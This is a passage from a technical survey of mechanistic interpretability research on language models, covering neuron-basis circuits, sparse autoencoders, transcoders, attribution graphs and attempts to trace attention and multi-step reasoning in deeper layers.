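Unlike SAEs, neurons are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error, so they only have to work about as well to be preferable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 4,096 output coordinates is a weighted sum of 14,336 neurons, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The nonlinear function, however, acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons.

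Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers", for example, the next verb should be "like", but with "manager" it should be "likes". The measure m is the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

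where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. They also did the reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and keeping the rest, and called the result completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 for the whole model and 0 for nothing, a circuit that reaches 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. If m falls to 0.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05.

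They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the activation's estimated effect on m. They estimated this effect with the same three rules as the R-lens, but also held the attention patterns fixed. For each type of sentence, they selected the units with the highest scores using 300 sentence pairs, then tested the circuits on 40 others.

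Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position, but circuits of around 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They were about as small as circuits of SAE features, even though the SAE circuits had the advantage of being able to include the whole unreconstructed part of an activation as one unit.

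This shows that a small number of neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that anyone can explain what each one does. Choosing between two verb forms is also an easy task, so Arora and colleagues tried naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires the intermediate step of identifying the state. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This is better evidence about the deeper layers because the state appears in neither the question nor the answer.

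### Were the late layers of InceptionV1 ever tangled?

Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, goes further than Arora and colleagues and argues that networks never had the tangles that SAEs are supposed to undo. Much of his evidence concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Its early layers had seemed readable, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues cite its curve detectors as neurons that clearly correspond to features. But researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer.

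According to Cammarata, problems in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with changes engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things in one neuron.

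Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah made famous. In 2019 they found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

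Other work on image models fits Cammarata's view less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs on the model's early layers, which had looked cleanest, and found curve detectors that individual neurons had not revealed, filling gaps in the known set. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Both models have old architectures, so Cammarata could answer that newer ones would do better.

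The last layer of an image classifier is also an easier case than the middle of a language model, because it comes just before the scores for a thousand known labels.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Because a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly active in either direction, he counts its positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the last group would contain roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, how many weak activations the auditor includes, and depth. A single figure for the whole model can hide differences between its early and late layers.

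Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows related branches during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these triggers would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. People can find a link between almost any two topics if they look for one, so watching a neuron develop during training is a better test than comparing the neuron's triggers afterwards. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

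### What the sceptics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata also thinks a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. It also reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gives the public too hopeful an idea of the field, because researchers can so far explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations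 of neurons matter.

Nanda had doubts about detailed explanations before the essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how their team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A description of a neuron covers what activates it or what it adds, while the inner workings include how thousands of neurons and attention heads produce an answer together. Understanding Google DeepMind's baseball neuron, for instance, did not explain how the model looks up sports. Even if only 3% of neurons remained unexplained, a circuit of 200 would contain about six of them, and any one could be essential.

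### Do descriptions predict what neurons do?

The promised technical results came in November 2026, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One shared expert runs on every token.

To test how many neurons matter at a time, the team first kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and layer, and set the rest to zero. Removing this 92.2% of expert activations in all layers at once raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. By the rough rule used above for SAEs, a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to about 1.8 times less training compute. That is not negligible,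 but it is much smaller than the tenfold reduction OpenAI reported for a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the kept neurons retain their exact values, while an SAE has to re-create the activation.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out the shared expert, which they didn't touch. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The figures agree if the shared expert has 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. Across 23 models, the share needed generally fell with size within a family, but the number of neurons rose.

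Expert neurons may be less selective than they look, according to the same post. If a router sends one expert only tokens from computer code, a neuron in that expert that responds to half its inputs will still respond only to code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

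Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron when it is strongly active, and which later ones use its output. They grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their method suits the deeper layers better than a list of activating texts, because a neuron far from both the input and the output may have a clear role among the neurons it connects to, even when the texts that activate it look unrelated.

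AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model, given only the description, predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. If the model is wrong on 5% of random passages and the neuron is active in one passage out of a thousand, it would produce about fifty false positives for every true positive.

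A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, put the simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. The simulation recovered 73% of what a perfect simulation could. For example, if removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation would recover 0.008, the description recovers about 0.006. The agents could also use a description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that they had found what drives the neuron, because they had to go beyond the examples.

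Tigges and colleagues cut weak activations in every layer at once, so their result applies to deep layers too, but the 2.9% figure doesn't show where the damage arises. A low average loss can also hide failures on hard questions, as it did in the J-space ablations in Sonnet 4.5. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, although some of the work probably carries over.

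### Describing a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, writing for Anthropic, started with each neuron's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, and tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated description based on its triggers doesn't mention the name. The neuron's sign matters as well. In the SwiGLU formula, one factor acts as a gate that keeps the product small when closed. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of the vector in its weights,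 and that opposite corresponds to "John".

A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. The older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs still holds, but many of those inputs call for the same output. This may also explain why Bills and colleagues did worse on later layers, since describing a neuron by what triggers it leaves out its effect on the output, which is what late neurons are for. Cammarata describes a similar case, a Titanic neuron whose apparently unrelated activations often came before the word "boat". The tool that had judged them unrelated looked only at earlier text.

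A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, researchers don't need a new dictionary for every layer, and they can compare a neuron in layer 12 with one in layer 25. However, the effect of that meaning can depend on the layer. In Sonnet 4.5, removing "France" from the earlier middle layers had different consequences than removing it from the later ones. The J-lens also works poorly on early layers, so its readings are more trustworthy for a neuron in layer 28 than for one in layer 2. At any depth, it may miss neurons whose function can't be expressed in words.

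Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons to practical use. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden.

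### Neurons and the residual stream may need different units

Superposition could occur in a language model without affecting its MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in these neurons. Compression is far more necessary in the stream because the neurons of all layers share its dimensions. Compressing features everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors adds that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

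If Linsefors is right, researchers can describe what an MLP block computes neuron by neuron, but they still need learned directions to read what the residual stream holds. This need grows with depth, because each layer adds more information to a vector with a fixed number of dimensions. A full list of neurons would also leave out the attention heads, which determine what information from the rest of the text reaches a neuron.

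## How are computations traced from layer to layer?

Whether researchers describe a layer by its neurons or by learned features, they still have to find out which units affect which later ones. They used activation patching to trace the first circuits through a full language model, and these circuits consisted of whole attention heads.

### Finding a circuit by patching

Patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one with the same structure. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary", the indirect object. In the corrupted version, three unrelated names replace Mary and the two Johns, so no name occurs twice. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If replacing a head's output on the clean prompt with its output from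 the corrupted run lowers this difference, the head contributes to the answer.

This doesn't show which later component uses the head's output. Path patching does, because it sends the corrupted output to one chosen component while the others still receive the clean output. In the two-number model with Rome and Paris, the full run gives Paris a score of 3. If we remove attention's output only from the final sum, the MLP still adds (−1,2) and Paris scores 2. If we remove it only from the MLP's input, Paris scores 1. Attention therefore contributes one point directly and two through the MLP.

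Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way and found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Layer numbers here start at 0.

| Layers | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 3 duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| 2–4 | 2 previous-token heads | At "went", record that "John" came before |
| 5–6 | 4 induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals the repetition |
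| 7–8 | 4 S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and add a signal that turns later heads away from that name |
| 9–10 | 3 name movers | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| 9–11 | 8 backup name movers | Do the same, mainly when the name movers are missing |
| 10–11 | 2 negative name movers | Lower the score of "Mary" |

When Wang and colleagues set every other head to its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the score difference. But when they removed all three name movers, the difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup heads made up for them. Someone who tested the name movers only by ablation might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

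The circuit also did not show what information the heads pass to each other. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers and found that the signal was whether a name came before or after "and". Researchers had previously thought that the model tracked the names' positions.

Finding the circuit by hand took many separate experiments. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a procedure that starts at the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes those that barely matter. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Every test requires another run of the model, so later methods estimate the effect of a patch from gradients:

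effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × rate at which the measure changes with the activation

One backward pass gives this rate for every component. The estimate can be poor when the patch is large enough to push a later component across a threshold.

An automated search over heads and MLP blocks still doesn't explain what any of them computes, and a head that moves names in one sentence may do something else in another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds circuits from learned features instead.

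### Transcoders

SAE features create a new problem, because the MLP block between two of them mixes its inputs nonlinearly. How much an earlier feature affects a later one then depends on whatever else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP block itself. A transcoder looks like an SAE, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input:

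MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the vector that enters the block, each f is the strength of a feature, d is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, and b is a fixed offset. Only a few strengths are above zero at any token. Each feature has an encoder vector e, and its strength depends on the dot product of e with x. If an earlier feature adds d and a later one has encoder vector e, the direct connection between them has weight d·e, which is the same on every prompt.

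### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea in March 2025 with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(l) for the residual stream at layer l, a(l) for the feature strengths and y(l) for the true MLP output, the equations are

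a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

estimate of y(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

The second line adds up what the features of layer l and all earlier layers write to layer l. Training minimises the squared error of these estimates, summed over layers, plus a penalty for each active feature of

λ tanh(c × length of its decoder vectors × its strength)

where λ and c are settings that the researchers choose, and the length covers the feature's decoder vectors for all layers together.

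Cross-layer features shorten the chains that researchers must follow. In many models, the residual-stream vector grows exponentially longer with depth. Normalisation divides by its length, so later layers have to keep strengthening old information to keep it readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1. For one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

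But a shorter chain may leave out steps that the model takes. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the sparsity penalty no matter how many layers it writes to. Suppose layer 3 turns A into B, and layer 6 turns B into C. Two features that follow these steps add about 2λ. A single feature in layer 3 that responds to A and writes both B and C adds only about λ, and it gives the same results as long as B never arises from anything else. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. This matters most for the deeper layers,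 where researchers hope to find the intermediate steps.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

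If the transcoder's estimates replace all the MLP outputs, its errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model, which differs from the full one in two ways:

- They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values from the original model's run.
- At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate.

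The local version preserves the original MLP outputs, according to Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Its predictions on that prompt match the model's exactly, but this is not evidence that the explanation is right. A transcoder whose features were never active would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP block.

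### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect each other on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the scores of likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. The routes run along the residual stream and through attention heads, whose patterns are now fixed. For an error term or an embedding, the node's own vector takes the place of the activation and decoder. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU threshold.

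Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a later feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0 to the later feature's input. A second feature contributes 0.4 and an error node contributes 0.6. The total input is 2.0, so the 30% from the error node is unexplained. No edges lead into an error node, so the researcher can't trace this part back any further.

The shares describe the feature's input and don't show what would happen if a source were removed. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, removing the 0.4 leaves 1.6, and the feature stays active. Removing the unexplained 0.6 leaves 1.4 and switches the feature off, so whether the feature is active can depend on the part of the input that remains unexplained.

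Errors also compound along a chain. Suppose an output score gets 70% of its input from feature A, A gets 70% from feature B, and B gets 70% from a token embedding, with error nodes supplying the rest each time. Each step is 70% explained, but only 34% (0.7³) of the output traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure the first quantity with a completeness score, the explained share of the inputs to nodes, weighted by how much each node matters. They measure the second with a replacement score, the share of the total influence that comes from the embeddings without passing through an error node.

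On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their longer chains can account for most of this gap. Raising completeness to the power of the path length gives 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the separate transcoders (0.78^3.7), although these path lengths come from a different prompt, the one about capitals.

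*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the graph the same way, but instead of an output token, it traces the score of a linear probe at a chosen token. The graph then shows which features produce a representation inside the model, even if that representation doesn't result in a single word.

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The three inputs in the example become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the feature in turn supplies 0.4 of the input to an output score, the first source has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the output along this path. For a matrix A of rescaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

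A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On a prompt about a made-up acronym, it left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A looser setting gave 236 nodes and 0.87, and a stricter one gave 27 nodes and 0.58. Readers therefore have to choose between a graph that they can follow and one that covers more of the computation.

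Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers name the features by hand and manually combine those with similar roles. For another prompt, which asked for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", they grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name than those near the input or output.

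### From one prompt to many

A graph describes one prompt, but the direct weights between transcoder features are the same on all prompts. In principle, researchers could use these weights to draw a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model. However, millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight from feature i to feature j by

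average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

which is zero for features that never occur together. This adjustment also hides suppression. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two never occur together and their connection disappears from the diagram.

Connections between features can help distinguish those that seem to mean the same thing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for colour codes, such as those used on web pages, and inhibiting it changed the answer when the model was asked about the code for green.

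They repeated the comparison with ten groups of similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature and 0.381 when it also saw the later features. Knowing a feature's connections therefore helped, but was often not enough to predict its effect.

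### What the graphs leave out

The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain them. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why any head attended to that token. Elhage and colleagues' analysis of induction in two-layer models had explained this step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the options but doesn't show how the model selected it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

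The graphs also contain only active features, but a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the inability features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, it is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to look for.

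Finally, the error nodes can contain the computation that researchers want to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. A transcoder is least likely to be accurate when reconstructing unusual inputs like this one.

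### Explaining where attention looks

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation of attention. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the current token, x_q, and at the earlier token, x_k:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If SAEs rewrite both vectors as sums of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features:

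contribution of features i and j = aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

where v is a feature's direction. Terms for the SAEs' offsets and errors make up the rest of the score. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5, for example, a pair adds 3 to the score. If 100 features are active at each token, a single head has 10,000 such pairs for every two tokens, so researchers look only at the largest.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" because a feature for first names matched one for titles that precede a name. These heads added the information at "Sally" that it was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads' queries matched both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".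 They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads had probably been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge covers only one layer. However, this gives up the linear effects through MLP blocks that transcoders were used to provide, so an attribution may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

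The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at all the other tokens. Error nodes also remain a problem. On the question about the war, the method showed that heads attended to the option that had a feature for correct answers. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model had computed that feature, error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

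### Replacing attention with learned features

Query-key transcoders learn features for attention directly. The post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trains one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys at every layer of GPT-2, so that together they reproduce the attention pattern of every head. Other transcoders replace the values and the MLP blocks. About 10–20 query or key features are active per token, and more are active in later layers than in early ones.

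One difficulty with this training is that most differences between attention scores have little effect on the attention pattern, because softmax gives low-scoring tokens almost no weight. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 for three tokens give the first more than 99.9% of the weight, and so do scores of 10, −3 and 0. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* therefore reconstructs only the parts of the queries and keys that affect the pattern.

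Another approach, from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined these heads with transcoders to produce graphs with nodes for attention as well as for MLP features. Neuronpedia offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* and lists, for each attention node, the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another.

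Retraining a model can also make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections became exactly zero. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. The resulting attribution graph describes the retrained model, which may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

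### Tracing the original model

Some researchers avoid replacement models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model's weights and its activations from a single run on one prompt to find the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly when a query and a key align in one of these parts.

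Researchers can trace computations in MLP blocks from neuron to neuron, since a few hundred neurons can account for a simple behaviour. Arora and colleagues calculate the edges between neurons with one backward pass per target, without training a second network. The resulting graph has no error nodes, but it still doesn't explain the attention patterns, because the calculation holds them fixed. They also report that their findings hold when the neurons are selected without pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so the method can be used for behaviours where nobody knows which contrast to test.

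Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly less interpretable than transcoders and produced clearly worse graphs. But Ameisen's team set every neuron below a threshold to zero, while Arora and colleagues selected the neurons that mattered for a particular behaviour.

### How often does tracing work?

Ameisen and colleagues' full replacement model, in which errors build up, predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts when it used their largest transcoder. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest tokens. It also excludes all the original model's mistakes, which are often the cases that most need explaining.

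Even when the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original, the resulting graph may not be useful. When the Anthropic team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers made this judgement themselves, before they could explain attention patterns. Even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model computed.

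Researchers outside Anthropic can now make such graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the method. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* used the open tools to group features automatically on two prompts about capitals. The resulting simplified graphs had an average completeness of about 0.83. Their average replacement score was about 0.53, which means that nearly half of the influence on the output still came from error nodes or from features that the simplification had removed, even though recalling a capital is one of the easier tasks for a language model.

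## Which computations in the deeper layers have been explained?

Several of the best-known explanations come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. The researchers labeled groups of features and tested the labels by changing the features' activity in the original model. Later work has repeated some of these tests on more prompts and on open models, with mixed results.

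### Recalling a fact in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that promote "Austin". The shortcut also contributed, through direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin".

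To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but only when the researchers activated them more strongly.

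These experiments covered a handful of prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested 50 prompts by swapping Jacobian-lens vectors. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Overall, the answer matching the new intermediate concept became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

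The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for only 10–15% of their variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the vector worked on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

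If the model computes an intermediate concept once and reuses it for many purposes, replacing that concept with another should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. In a larger test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may have represented it in some other form.

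The longest chain in this work has three steps. Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 49. The lens showed the intermediate result 21 at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

None of this explains how the model gets from "Texas" to "Austin". The graph represents that step as a set of weights between features. These weights show that the model has learned the fact, but not how its neurons and attention heads retrieve it. The same is true of the step from "Dallas" to "Texas", which is a factual lookup much like finding an athlete's sport.

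### Finding an opposite in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model might have a separate circuit for each language or one shared circuit.

The graphs had most of their parts in common. Early features at the word "small" represented its meaning. At the end of the prompt, features in the first few layers represented the language, and features for opposites were active in the middle layers. Together, these features activated features for largeness, which the model then expressed in the right language.

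The researchers could change each of the three parts separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as they were on the English prompt, which is far outside the model's normal range.

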